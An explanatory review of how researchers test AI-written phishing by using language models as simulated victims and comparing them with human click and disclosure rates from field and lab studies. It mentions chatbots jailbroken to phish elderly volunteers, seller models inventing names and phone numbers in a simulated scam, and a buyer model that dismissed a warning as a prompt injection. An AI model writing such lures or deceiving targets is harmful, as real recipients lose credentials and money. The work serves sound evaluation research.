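# Calibrating simulated phishing targets against human click and disclosure data

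## What does it mean to calibrate a simulated phishing target?

Phishing is a fraud in which an attacker sends a message posing as someone the recipient has reason to trust, such as a bank or an employer, and asks them to click a link, give a password or open an attachment. Spear phishing targets one person and includes details about them in the message. Language models write such messages fluently and cheaply, so AI developers and outside researchers test how well a given model does it. In some of these tests, a second language model plays the recipient in place of a human, and the testers look at how it responds.

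Calibrating a simulated phishing target means comparing the responses of the language model that plays the recipient with what human recipients did with the same messages. The human data is the standard used to measure how far off the model's responses are.

Suppose Maria, a school librarian, gets an email that seems to come from the school's IT desk. It says her shared calendar will stop updating on Friday unless she signs in again through a link. The email is a *lure*, which is a message or the opening of a conversation meant to make the recipient click, comply or disclose something. The pretext (a calendar problem) and the request (to sign in) make up the *scenario*, and several attackers could each write their own lure for it. If an AI system wrote the email, that system is the *attacker model*, and the test is meant to measure its ability. If the lure is sent to a thousand librarians,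 the share who follow the link is the *click rate*, and the share who go on to type in their password is the *disclosure rate*.

A *simulated target* is a language model instructed to respond as the recipient of a lure. Its instructions include a *persona*, a description of a person, such as a 52-year-old school librarian who is always rushed on Fridays. Testers may invent the persona or base it on a real participant.

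A simulated phishing target is an artificial recipient of fake phishing attacks. Security staff use the phrase "simulated phishing" differently, for the fake attacks that employers send to real employees as training.

### Why evaluators replace people

Testing lures on people is slow, even though writing the emails is quick. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on 7,741 employees of a German university. Language models wrote the personalised emails from public web pages about each recipient, at about three cents per email. But the team also had to work with data protection offices at two institutions and fit the study into awareness training that the university's administration and staff committee had approved. The researchers reviewed all the emails by hand and removed four. All participants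 received a briefing a week before the first lure, the lures over two weeks, and a debriefing a week after the last one.

The briefing shows why consent is difficult. The university required it, and Czybik and colleagues concede that it biased the study by making people aware that phishing might be coming. Without any warning, though, researchers are deceiving people who never agreed to take part. Simulated phishing can also cause harm. CREST's *Phishing your staff*, a guide from a British centre for research on security threats, reports that fake attacks on employees do change behaviour, but that enforced training and punishment for those who click damage their psychological wellbeing, while brief training does not.

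Simulated targets avoid these problems and cost very little. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) studies a marketplace scam in which a seller offers free furniture, collects a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. This is not phishing, but the test works the same way. Language models played both seller and buyer in 1,200 conversations, which cost $18.12 in total. A simulated target also starts each conversation fresh, whereas a person who has clicked once and landed on a training page is on guard the next time.

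### How such a test runs

The tester first writes or generates a persona and puts it into the instructions of the model that will play the recipient. This simulated target then receives the lure, which may be a finished email or the first line of a chat with an attacker model. The target either picks an action from a menu (open the link, delete the message, and so on) or replies in its own words until the conversation ends. To score the result, some tests have another language model, the judge, grade the transcript, while others use a program to record which action the target took.

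*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), Meta's suite of security tests, includes an early simulated phishing target with a judge. A language model generated random victim profiles, each with an occupation, interests, a locale and a cultural background. The attacker model chatted with a simulated victim, trying to build rapport and persuade it to make a mistake such as installing malware or leaking company secrets. The judge then scored each attacker model across 250 such cases. According to Meta's *Spear Phishing* documentation, the judge model also plays the victim, which matters for calibration.

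Human graders scored the attackers from 1 (repetitive and unconvincing) to 5 (excellent). OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo averaged about 2.90, Meta's own Llama 3 405B scored 2.62, and Mixtral 8x22B, an open model from the French company Mistral, scored 1.53.

Wan and colleagues checked the judge against human ratings. Four people rated the outputs of five models on the same ten cases without knowing which model had produced which, and the judge's scores correlated with theirs at r = 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. The judge therefore grades conversations much as people do. But the four people were grading transcripts, and nobody tried the attacker models on a human victim, so the correlation doesn't establish whether a person in the victim's place would have opened the attachment. Wan and colleagues list among their limitations that the simulated victims "may not behave like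 real people".

A persuasiveness grade also doesn't show whether the victim did anything. Squire avoided this problem by having the simulated buyer end each conversation with a marker for one of three actions: paying in advance, agreeing to pay on delivery, or walking away. The software hid the marker from the seller and counted a payment only if the seller had already supplied an account to pay into.

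*From Trust to Compromise* (Tewari, Arachchilage and colleagues, ACL 2026) presents PhishSim, a simulator with a stricter test of success. According to the paper, earlier simulators looked only at requests for personal information within the chat. PhishSim verifies a compromise by having the simulated victim complete a step outside the conversation, such as submitting credentials on a malicious platform. If Maria's stand-in wrote "thanks, I'll sign in now" and stopped there, PhishSim would record no success. This is a real improvement, because a victim who agrees to sign in has not yet given away a password. But a language model still takes the outside step, so the stricter test does not make the simulated victim any more like a human.

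### Why the stand-in needs checking

The marketplace test shows how much the choice of persona matters. Squire wrote four buyer personas, ranging from credulous to guarded. Three of them paid in 87–92% of the conversations in which the seller model went along with the scam. The guarded buyer, who wanted some sign that a traceable person was behind the offer, paid in 21%. A few sentences of persona text therefore changed the success rate by about 70 percentage points, and without data on human buyers nobody can tell which figure is closer to how real people behave. For this reason, Squire does not present the rates as comparable to those of real people.

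The sellers' ranking also changed. Against the credulous buyer, OpenAI's GPT was paid in all 30 of its conversations and Moonshot's Kimi in 90% of its own. Against the guarded buyer, Kimi ranked first of the ten models at 63%, mostly by inventing names and phone numbers, and GPT was never paid. Differences between the buyers may explain some of this, because each model played against a copy of itself, so the results mix the seller's skill with the buyer's gullibility.

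Simulated targets also make mistakes that only a machine would make. People often ignore scam warnings, but not because they take them for prompt injections, meaning text planted to hijack a model's instructions. Some sellers broke off the scam and warned the buyer, and in 35 conversations Meta's model Muse, playing the buyer, reasoned that such a warning was a prompt injection. In one of these conversations, it decided to ignore the warning and paid.

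In *Toward Building Behavioral Testbeds for Security and Privacy*, Asadi, Appiah and colleagues (2025) call simulated people of this kind "crash dummies", an image they credit to a 2007 paper by John Bowles. Their proposal, a poster on work in progress, starts from 128 personas they found in 35 articles on security and privacy. They plan to have three language models play these personas in standard situations. In the phishing example, the available actions include deleting the email, marking it as spam, clicking links and downloading attachments.

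The proposal comes with three measures of quality. The one closest to realism is the Persona Fidelity Index. Each persona has traits with values from 1 to 5, risk tolerance for example. A language model looks at what the persona did and assigns the same traits a second set of values. With C for the list of intended values and S for the list of observed ones, the index is the cosine of the angle between them:

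PFI = (C · S) / (|C| |S|)

Cosine similarity depends only on the direction of the two lists, not their magnitude, so a persona assigned a 1 on every trait gets a perfect score even if it behaves like a 5 on every trait. A better formula would still only test whether the model follows its description.

Another measure, the Behavioral Diversity Index, is the entropy of the actions, −Σ p(a) log p(a), where p(a) is the share of personas that take action a. It is highest when personas are spread evenly over the available actions. Real recipients may not be spread evenly, since nine in ten of those who got the personalised emails in the German study did not click. The last measure, the Vulnerability Detection Rate, counts the distinct security weaknesses a persona finds per scenario, and the plan is to compare the models' results with those of three expert analysts.

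None of these measures uses human clicks. That is reasonable for a poster, and Asadi and colleagues offer their output as material for expert review, not as firm predictions. But the crash-test dummy metaphor implies that the simulation has been checked against human data. Engineers trust crash-test dummies because they have compared how the dummies' chests and necks respond to a blow with measurements on human bodies.

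### Three comparisons

The equivalent for phishing is a *matched design*, in which people and personas receive the same lures and choose among the same actions. The tester can then compare their results in three ways.

*Absolute agreement* is how close the simulated success rates are to the human ones. *Rank agreement* is how closely the order of items by simulated success rate matches their order by human success rate, even if the rates themselves differ. The items may be lures or the attacker models that wrote them. *Per-persona agreement* is how often a persona makes the same choice as the person it was modelled on, so it requires personas drawn from real participants. No published phishing study appears to have made all three comparisons on one set of lures, so the evidence has to come from phishing experiments on people, tests of simulated security behaviour, and studies of persuasion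 and user simulation in other fields.

A simulator can do well on one comparison and badly on the others. Suppose 1,000 people each receive four lures, and each person has a persona that receives the same four. All figures below are invented.

| Who receives the lures | Lure A | Lure B | Lure C | Lure D | All four | Persona and person choose alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8% | 9% | 11% | 12% | 10% | – |
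| "Eager" personas | 50% | 62% | 71% | 77% | 65% | 38% |
| "Backwards" personas | 12% | 11% | 9% | 8% | 10% | 82% |
| "Mixed-up" personas | 8% | 9% | 11% | 12% | 10% | 82% |
| "Never-click" personas | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |

The eager personas click far too often but rank the four lures in the same order as humans do. The backwards personas match the overall human click rate exactly and stay within 4 points of the human rate on every lure, but they rank the lures in reverse. This can happen because the human rates are so close together. If every simulated rate is within e points of the human rate, the order of two lures is guaranteed to match only when their human rates differ by more than 2e. Here e is 4, so the human rates would have to differ by more than 8 points, and the best and worst lures are only 4 points apart.

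The mixed-up personas match the people on every rate and every rank, but the wrong personas click. When a person clicked, that person's own persona clicked only about one time in ten, no more often than chance would give. The mixed-up personas still reach 82% agreement because most people and most personas ignore most lures, and a lure that both ignore counts as a match. Personas that never click reach 90% for the same reason, without predicting a single click. Per-persona agreement therefore needs a formula that discounts these easy matches. If every persona made the same choice as its person on every lure, the rates and ranks would also be correct, but correct rates and ranks don't imply that each persona matches its own person.

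Which comparison a tester needs depends on what the tester wants to claim.

"This model fools 10% of people" is a claim about a rate, so it depends on absolute agreement. It should also specify a population and a setting. In Czybik and colleagues' study, personalised emails written by language models had a click rate of 10.0% among university staff who knew that phishing training was under way, and the rate might well differ in another workplace. A tester using the eager personas would report 65%. That number might still be useful after *recalibration*, which means adjusting simulated results with human data so that they estimate human rates, but only if the tester has some human data.

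The claim that one model phishes better than another depends on rank agreement, meaning that simulated targets and people must rank the attacker models in the same order. Wan and colleagues drew a similar conclusion when they judged the Llama 3 models unlikely to pose a greater risk to third parties than the public alternatives. Such a comparison can hold even when the simulated rates are badly wrong, but it fails if the personas reverse the human ranking, however accurate their average rate. It also fails when the simulated target is so gullible that every attacker succeeds. In the marketplace test, GPT and two Chinese models, GLM and Qwen, all closed 100% of their conversations with the credulous buyer, so they cannot be ranked on that buyer.

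Predicting whether a particular person would click requires each persona to match the person it simulates. An employer might use such predictions to decide who gets extra training. If the simulation got the total number of clicks right but mixed up which personas clicked, the employer would book the right number of places but send mostly the wrong people.

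## What do human click and disclosure rates measure?

All three comparisons need a human rate to set beside the simulated one, and a single phishing email produces several. For Maria to give away her password, the email has to get past the school's spam filter, and she has to open it, follow the link and type the password into the page. Some recipients drop out at every step, so the click rate is lower than the open rate, and the disclosure rate is lower still. A tester has to decide which of these rates a simulated target should match.

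### From delivery to disclosure

*Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports how many people reached each step in an experiment on 9,129 employees of a large American university. Lateral phishing comes from inside an organisation, usually from an account the attacker has already taken over, so these emails carried internal addresses. GPT-4 and a communications professional were given the same prompts, and each wrote one email for each of three scenarios: a supervisor asking for details about professional development, a university address taking reservations for eclipse glasses, and an unfamiliar colleague offering remote work. Each employee got one of the six emails.

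GPT-4 is now far behind the best models, so the experiment's comparison of AI and human writers is out of date. Its counts are still useful because the other experiments below that sent phishing emails to people's real inboxes didn't measure what people did after clicking.

| Scenario | Author | Recipients | Opened | Clicked | Entered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's request | Human | 1,541 | 62.0% | 21.7% | 10.6% |
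| Supervisor's request | GPT-4 | 1,490 | 61.7% | 21.3% | 11.1% |
| Eclipse glasses | Human | 1,591 | 36.1% | 6.7% | 2.5% |
| Eclipse glasses | GPT-4 | 1,479 | 40.4% | 10.3% | 4.2% |
| Job offer | Human | 1,520 | 54.7% | 4.5% | 1.2% |
| Job offer | GPT-4 | 1,508 | 47.4% | 4.8% | 0.9% |

Overall, 50.3% of recipients opened their email, 11.5% clicked and 5.1% entered data. Of those who opened the email, 23% clicked, and 44% of those who clicked entered data.

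The scenarios rank differently by opens than by clicks. More people opened the job offer than the eclipse email (51% against 38%), but the eclipse email got nearly twice as many clicks (8.4% against 4.7%). Perhaps people opened the job offer out of curiosity and then recognised it as phishing, since the university's security team named fake job offers as the most common phishing attack there.

The share of clickers who go on to disclose data also varies between emails. About half of those who clicked on the supervisor's request entered data, but only 23% of those who clicked on the job offer did. Multiplying the click rate by 0.44 gives roughly the right disclosure rate for the eclipse email, but nearly double the actual rate for the job offer.

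An email's lead in clicks can be larger than its lead in data entry. Among the 452 recipients of the eclipse email who supervised other staff, GPT-4's version got 17.6% clicks against 9.8% for the human version, but the data entry rates were closer, at 6.6% (15 people) and 5.3% (12 people). These counts are far too small to support the conclusion that GPT-4 was better at getting clicks but no better at getting passwords. Across the whole staff, GPT-4's eclipse email got about 55% more clicks and 67% more data entry than the human version.

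Neither a click nor a recorded disclosure shows that the person believed the email. Czybik and colleagues told their participants not to click on links even if they suspected the exercise, presumably because some people click to see what happens. The software at the American university did not save the credentials people typed, so it would have counted a joke password as a disclosure.

Both research teams kept spam filters from blocking their emails, but real attackers have to get past those filters. A click rate among people who received a lure is therefore not an attacker's success rate per email sent. At Bethany and colleagues' university, about 5% of phishing attempts got past the automatic defences over 60 days. Personalised emails may get through much more often. When Czybik and colleagues exposed 3,949 of their emails to the German university's filter, it flagged only one.

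Even with the filter off, some addresses are dead, so the rate depends on whether researchers divide by emails sent or emails delivered. In the German study, 96% of the personalised emails arrived, but only 80% of the generic ones written by a language model did. The published rate of 10.0% for personalised emails divides by emails sent, while the 3.9% for generic emails divides by emails delivered. Dividing by emails delivered raises the personalised rate to 10.4%. The correction is small here, but it grows with the share of emails that never arrive.

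Disclosing a genuine password does not by itself cause a loss. In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues estimate an attacker's revenue by multiplying the payoff from a successful attack by the click rate and by q, the probability that a click yields money. They report that the literature has no credible estimate of q, so they use conversion rates from online marketing, which range from 0.6% to 7.9%. For fully automated phishing at American wages, with the click rate held constant, that range takes the estimated profit from a loss of $11 an hour to a gain of about $310 an hour.

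### How often people fall for AI-written lures

Czybik and colleagues compared click rates for four kinds of email. The two generic emails, a password-reset message adapted from the university's earlier training and a survey invitation written by GPT-4o, had a combined click rate of 3.9%. Emails personalised by language models had a rate of 10.0%. A senior researcher also wrote 100 personalised emails by hand, spending five minutes reading and two minutes writing for each. These had a rate of 24.2%, with 24 clicks from 99 delivered emails.

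The jump from 3.9% to 10.0% overstates the effect of personalisation. Nobody can personalise an email to someone with no public web pages, so most of the generic emails went to people without any, and those people clicked less. Czybik and colleagues also sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen employees who did have web pages. Of the 547 emails that arrived, 32 (5.9%) got a click. Personalised emails still did clearly better among comparable people, but their click rate was about 1.7 times the generic rate, not 2.6 times.

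The benefit of personalisation also varied with profile length. Employees with short or medium profiles clicked on about 12% of the personalised emails. Those with the longest profiles clicked on 6.3%, barely more than their 5.5% for generic emails. Czybik and colleagues found that the models reused fewer details from long profiles and drifted further from their topics, which may explain the smaller benefit.

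Personalisation also changes what a click rate measures. In the American experiment, about 1,500 people received each email, so each email had its own click rate. In the German experiment, each personalised email went to one person, who either clicked or didn't. The 10.0% rate is therefore an average for the method used to write more than 3,000 emails, which can't be ranked individually.

The rates were far higher in Heiding and colleagues' experiment. They recruited 101 people around universities, using flyers and mailing lists, and randomly divided them into four groups. The click rate was 12% for a lightly adapted spam email, 54% for both an email by human experts and fully automated emails from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 56% for AI-written emails that a human could correct.

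Personalised AI-written emails had a click rate of 54% in Heiding and colleagues' experiment and 10% in Czybik and colleagues' experiment. Heiding and colleagues' participants had signed up to receive "targeted marketing emails" and had told the researchers their affiliation and field, which helped the tool find the right person. Czybik and colleagues' participants were German employees who had just received a warning about phishing. The attacker models also differed, since Czybik and colleagues used small open models that ran on their own hardware. We can't tell how much each difference contributed to the gap, so neither figure can serve as the single human click rate that a persona should reproduce.

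A formatting error may have raised the 54% click rate for human experts. It expanded the link in 11 of the 24 expert emails, and those 11 had a click rate of 72%. That leaves five clicks from the 13 emails without the error, or 38%. With numbers this small, the error may have made no difference, but it could also be why the experts matched the AI.

Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, recruited 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California and sent each of them one to three emails written by chatbots. Twelve people (11%) clicked at least once. The rate per email was 4.5%, or 12 successes from 268 emails, and a simulation that shows each persona one email should aim for this lower rate. Heiding and Lermen think the volunteers were more cautious than usual because they had agreed to take part in a study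 about emails and received several within days.

A conversation gives an attacker more opportunity to persuade than an email does. In a romance-baiting scam, someone builds an emotional bond with the victim over weeks, then steers them into a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues simulated the bonding stage with 22 participants in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. Each participant chatted on WhatsApp for seven days with two partners they believed to be human. One was a trained staff member, and the other was an AI agent that split up its messages, added typos and waited before replying. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. About ten participants (46%) did so for the AI and about four (18%) for the human.

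Participants had to talk to both partners for at least 15 minutes a day, so the 46% applies to people who had already stayed for a week. Ten of the 32 who enrolled withdrew before the end. The AI recommended a productivity app and the humans recommended a puzzle game, and some people may have preferred the productivity app.

### Clicks, role-play and stated intentions

Many researchers study phishing in settings they control instead of in real inboxes. The rates tend to come out higher there, sometimes absurdly so.

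In *Eyes on the Phish(er)*, Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues (2024) asked 115 students and staff in New Zealand to imagine they were temporary office workers running the mailbox for a university club's event. They had 15 minutes to deal with 20 or 30 emails, four of which were phishing, and nobody had told them that phishing was involved. The four phishing emails succeeded with 30%, 70%, 82% and 88% of participants. Only one person avoided all four. For comparison, the most successful email in the American field experiment got data from 11% of its recipients.

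Participants rated the scenario's realism 5.75 out of 7 on average, so a test can feel realistic and still produce rates several times higher than those in the field. The role-play probably raised the rates, because the participants' task was to process email and they had no real account or employer to protect. The order of the four lures is also hard to interpret, because it partly reflects how much each lure required of participants. The 30% lure required credit card details, the two in the middle required a login, and the 88% lure required only a click on an attachment.

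Surveys are further removed from behaviour because they record what people say they would do. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) told 180 American workers that they would see simulated phishing emails, had GPT-4o write eight for each of them, and asked whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it. Participants chose to open the link in 36.9% of cases. The share rose from 31.9% when the email mentioned only their workplace to 43.0% when it also used their name, job, duties, a coworker and a shared project. Francia and colleagues call this measure *click intention* and stress that it is not observed clicking.

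These people knew that every email was phishing, yet they chose the link far more often than the German employees clicked on one. Some may have answered as if the email were real, or judged how tempting it was. The menu also affects the comparison, because it had no option to ignore the email, which is what most people in a field experiment do, and because a worker who chose "investigate" might in practice investigate by clicking.

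A classification task measures whether people can recognise phishing when they are looking for it. For *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)*, Winokur, Treiman and colleagues (2026) wrote matched pairs of phishing and legitimate emails for an invented company, drawing partly on the cues in the NIST Phish Scale. Participants completed a short training module on such cues, then labelled each email and rated their confidence. Someone can do well at this and still click a phishing link on a busy day, because nothing in an ordinary inbox prompts them to look for cues. Heiding and colleagues gave language models essentially the same task when testing them as phishing detectors.

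A persona's answer most resembles a survey response. A simulated target that receives one email and a menu of actions, as in Asadi and colleagues' plan, is in much the same position as Francia and colleagues' participants. The email is already in front of it, no other work competes for its attention, and its choice has no consequences. Its answer is a statement of what a person would do, so the fairest human comparison is the intention people state in a survey with the same email and menu. The persona's answers could differ from a field click rate even if it imitated survey participants perfectly.

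The setup of a simulation can change the task it tests. If the instructions mention security or ask whether the email is suspicious, the persona is classifying. If it gets a full inbox, a job to finish and tools that open links, the task is closer to Zhuo and colleagues' role-play. An attacker model that chats with it for many turns brings the task closer to the romance-scam experiment. None of these is a field experiment, in which half the recipients may never open the email. A persona that always reads the lure should at least be compared with the click rate among people who opened it, which was 23% in the American experiment, rather than the 11.5% among all recipients. The match is still imperfect, because those people had chosen to open the email.

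Stated intentions might still rank lures correctly. More personal detail raised click intention in the survey, and personalised emails were more effective than generic ones in the German field experiment. This agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because it covers only one broad contrast and the two studies used different people and different emails.

### How many people it takes to rank two lures

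Human rates are estimates too. If a share p of n people click, and they act independently, the 95% margin of error is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a click rate of 54% among 25 people, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.54 × 0.46 / 25) ≈ 0.195, or about 20 points either way. The true rate for Heiding and colleagues' automated emails could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 74%. The margin for the difference between two such groups is larger, at about 28 points either way.

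That is precise enough to separate 54% from 12%, and the researchers chose their sample size to detect a large effect of this kind. But it is too imprecise to show that the AI and the experts were "on par", as Heiding and colleagues describe them, because the data would also fit a true gap of 25 points in either direction.

To plan an experiment, one can turn the calculation around and ask how many people each lure needs. With a 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists, the number per lure is approximately

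n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Distinguishing a click rate of 10% from one of 20% takes about 200 people per lure, while distinguishing 10% from 12% takes about 3,800. Comparing two lures with rates that close would take some 7,700 people in total, as many as the whole German study.

Differences in disclosure rates are even harder to detect than differences in click rates. If half of the people who click also enter a password, click rates of 10% and 12% become disclosure rates of 5% and 6%, and telling those apart takes more than 8,000 people per lure. Human experiments therefore measure disclosure less precisely than clicks, although disclosure matters more to the victim. This helps explain why so many researchers measure only clicks.

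Heiding and Lermen's results by chatbot show how this affects the ranking of attacker models. The last column gives 95% Wilson intervals, a type of margin of error that also works for small counts and zeros.

| Chatbot that wrote the email | Emails | Successful | Rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 91 | 8 | 8.8% | 4.5–16% |
| Claude | 22 | 1 | 4.5% | 0.8–22% |
| Grok | 83 | 3 | 3.6% | 1.2–10% |
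| DeepSeek | 40 | 0 | 0% | 0–9% |
| GPT | 33 | 0 | 0% | 0–10% |

(The email counts add up to 269, one more than the reported total.) The intervals are wide enough that GPT's true rate could be 10% and Meta's 5%, even though Meta's chatbot ranks first. Claude ranks second because of a single click, without which it would tie for last. If anything, the intervals are too narrow, because many participants received more than one email and their responses aren't independent. Differences in pretext may also have helped some chatbots. One of Meta's emails offered free coffee at a charity event, which would appeal to people regardless of who wrote it.

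In the romance-scam result, 46% of participants installed the AI's app and 18% installed the human's, but the difference is less certain than those rates suggest. Every participant met both partners, so the evidence for a difference comes from those who installed only one app. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time if everyone who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, and about 18% of the time if nobody installed both.

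Large experiments do support some rankings. In Bethany and colleagues' data, the supervisor's request clearly drew more clicks (21.5% across both versions) than the job offer (4.7%). They also found that GPT-4's eclipse email did significantly better than the human one. In the other two scenarios, they found no significant difference between GPT-4 and the human in clicks or data entry, even with about 1,500 recipients per email. In both, the email with the higher click rate had the lower data entry rate.

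Human data can therefore rank lures that differ a lot, and broad methods such as generic and personalised writing, but it can rarely rank capable attacker models against each other. Comparing ten models with click rates around 10%, each two points from its neighbour, would take roughly 38,000 recipients, and each comparison between neighbours would still have a one-in-five chance of missing the difference. This limits what anyone can learn when people and personas disagree. If personas put Grok ahead of Claude, the seniors' clicks give no good reason to reject that order and don't confirm the opposite one.

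## How are people and personas given the same lure?

If people and personas respond differently to a lure, the tester needs to know that the personas are the reason. Everything else must therefore be the same for both: the wording of the lure, the surrounding emails, the available actions, and what the recipients already know about phishing.

No published study has run the full matched design, though most of its parts have been done separately. Francia and colleagues showed their emails to people but not to personas. Miao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?*, sent phishing emails only to language models, which played the staff of a simulated company. Flemings and Annavaram (2026), in *PrivacySIM*, matched personas to 1,000 real people question by question, but the questions were about sharing data with chatbots and AI agents. In an early attempt, Asfour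 and Murillo (2023) gave a language model broad personality traits and had it react to phishing emails. *Towards Neural Network based Cognitive Models of Dynamic Decision-Making by Humans* (2024) points out that this work did not model any particular person.

### Who receives which lure

Suppose a tester compares four attacker models by having each write one lure for each of the same ten scenarios, including Maria's calendar email, for a total of 40 lures. Heiding and Lermen couldn't tell how much of Meta's lead came from an offer of free coffee. If all four attackers write the free-coffee email, they all benefit from the offer. The tester also gives them the same brief, uses the first email each one produces, and sends every email from the same address with the same style of link.

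The tester then recruits 2,000 people and sends each of them four lures, one from each attacker and each on a different scenario. A program assigns the combinations at random, while ensuring that every lure reaches the same number of people. That gives 8,000 responses, or 200 per lure. Each person's persona receives the same four lures in the same order. Nobody learns that they clicked a lure until the experiment ends.

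At a click rate of 10%, the standard error for a single lure given to 200 people is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 200) ≈ 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points. An attacker's rate averages over ten lures and 2,000 people, so its standard error is 0.7 points.

The standard error of the difference between two attackers is about 0.95 points, so the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 2.7 points. Two individual lures have to differ by about 6 points before the difference is unlikely to be chance, so the human data would give no reliable ranking of most of the 40 lures for the personas to reproduce. The 0.7-point figure also applies only to these ten scenarios, and another ten might suit a different attacker.

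### Writing the personas

Each persona is based on one person's earlier answers to a questionnaire. Flemings and Annavaram built theirs from up to three kinds of information: demographics, experience with AI and chatbots, and general attitudes to privacy. They left out the questions whose answers they wanted to predict, along with the person's answers to them. They also kept the wording of those questions as close as possible to what the original participants had read.

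A phishing questionnaire would cover different things, such as the person's job, workload, email habits and online accounts. It could be long. For example, over 2,000 people answered more than 500 questions for *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset for building digital copies of survey participants.

The tester should finish the personas before seeing any of the lures in the final test. A tester who knows that a calendar email is coming may innocently add that Maria depends on her calendar. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), a tool for trying out experiments on simulated participants, has a model write the participants' biographies "without sight of the study", and the same precaution makes sense for personas of real people.

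The questionnaire can also reveal the experiment, because people who answer ten questions about phishing will be suspicious of their email the next day. It's safer to send the questionnaire weeks ahead and mix any security questions in with many others.

### The same inbox and the same choices

Miao and colleagues come closest to a realistic simulated inbox. They built it from the archived emails of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, and gave each of 149 simulated employees a persona and a mail history. The simulation had eight phishing emails for every 100 legitimate ones. At that ratio, an inbox with four lures would need 50 ordinary emails.

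The simulated employees could click a link, open an attachment, ignore the email or flag it as phishing. Miao and colleagues measured how well these decisions separated phishing from ordinary mail, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The score was 0.81 when the attacker wrote to a random colleague and 0.46 when the email came from the recipient's boss's boss. No humans read the same emails, so nobody knows whether the simulated employees were fooled too easily, though the drop seems plausible because people do obey senior managers.

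Clicks on ordinary mail also help to explain a high click rate on lures. Miao and colleagues found that their agents sent too many messages, and they suspect that training models to be helpful makes them over-responsive. If personas follow most links in harmless newsletters and people follow few, the personas click readily in general, so their clicks on lures don't show that they are especially gullible.

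Researchers can't easily copy 2,000 people's private mail into a language model, so the people and the personas would probably both work through an invented inbox, like the one Zhuo and colleagues used for their temporary office workers. This makes the comparison fair, but it calibrates the personas against people in a role-play, who click far more than people do at work.

Both groups also need the same available actions, which should include leaving an email unread, opening it, following the link, typing into the page, replying, reporting and deleting. People can also check a message in other ways, such as phoning the IT desk. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026), a study of scams between language models, lists such "off-platform actions" among those that text-only agents can hardly imitate. The persona should carry out each step with a tool, as the victims in PhishSim do, rather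 than answer a survey question such as "would you click?"

A tester can keep the procedure identical for people and personas by writing it once, as a program. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (Liu, Shang et al., 2026) reduces every contact with a participant to two commands. "Show" presents information, and "Ask" poses a question and collects the answer. The rest of the program doesn't depend on whether a person or a model is answering. Liu and colleagues use language models as the participants, but a tester could connect the same script to a web page for people.

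They also had 12 social scientists use the tool to rebuild published studies they knew well. The group had to review 98 points that the tool flagged as missing, unclear or contradictory in the studies' descriptions. Anyone adding personas to an old phishing experiment will have the same problem, so it's better to plan the human and persona halves together.

### No hint that phishing is the subject

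*SCRIPTMIND* (2026), a study of a system that warns people during scam calls, told participants in advance about a possible scam, and they started out highly suspicious. A prompt can make a persona suspicious in the same way. Miao and colleagues told their simulated employees to watch out for phishing, to imitate the caution of real staff. That may be a reasonable guess about how careful staff are, but in a matched design the caution should come from the person's own profile.

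If an ethics board requires a warning, as Czybik and colleagues' university did, the personas need it too, in the same words and the same number of days before the first lure.

### Repeated runs and refusals

A person responds to each lure once, but a persona can respond many times, and its answer may change from run to run. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, ran most of their simulated users 30 times under each condition.

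Repeated runs improve the estimated click rate more when responses vary within each persona than when they vary between personas. Suppose 200 personas receive a lure and the overall click rate is 10%. If every persona clicks in about a tenth of its runs, running each one ten times reduces the standard error from 2.1 percentage points to 0.7. If instead 20 personas always click and 180 never do, the standard error stays at 2.1 because the repeats don't add new personas to the sample.

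Repeating the simulation would be inexpensive. If each persona gets all four lures in one inbox, ten runs of 2,000 personas make 20,000 sessions. These would cost about $3,000 in total, even at ten times Squire's cost per conversation.

In some runs, the model will refuse to take part in the simulation. A refusal is different from a persona deleting the email, and the tester has to decide beforehand how to count it. In an invented example, lure A gets 10 clicks in 100 runs and no refusals, while lure B gets 8 clicks, 52 runs without a click, and 40 refusals. Lure A has the higher click rate, 10% to 8%, if refusals count as not clicking, but lure B has the higher rate, 13% to 10%, if the tester excludes them.

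Lin and colleagues recorded answers outside the available options as "Unknown", which at least keeps refusals visible. The tester can report the click rate with and without refusals in the total, along with the number of refusals. If two lures swap places between the two calculations, the tester should not rank one above the other.

### Lures that fit only one person

The 40 lures in the example are fixed texts that anyone could receive. Personalised lures can't be ranked individually, but the tester can still compare attackers by having each one write to every participant and averaging the results by attacker and scenario.

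The persona also needs the facts that the lure uses. If an email mentions Maria's colleague Tom and the book fair they are organising, Maria knows whether Tom exists. A persona that knows only her age and job can't tell, and may accept him. Whether such details are right matters to real recipients. In *Artificial Scams*, a master's thesis from Milan, Maroni (2026) tested an automated system that worked from only an email address, and found that the correct name was essential to credibility and that a relevant topic made people considerably more likely to click.

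*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) describes the same gap in human readers. Testing personalised emails on their real targets raised ethical concerns, so the researchers had neutral readers rate how suspicious the emails seemed. Like a persona without the relevant facts, these readers could judge whether a story was plausible but had no personal knowledge of whether it was true.

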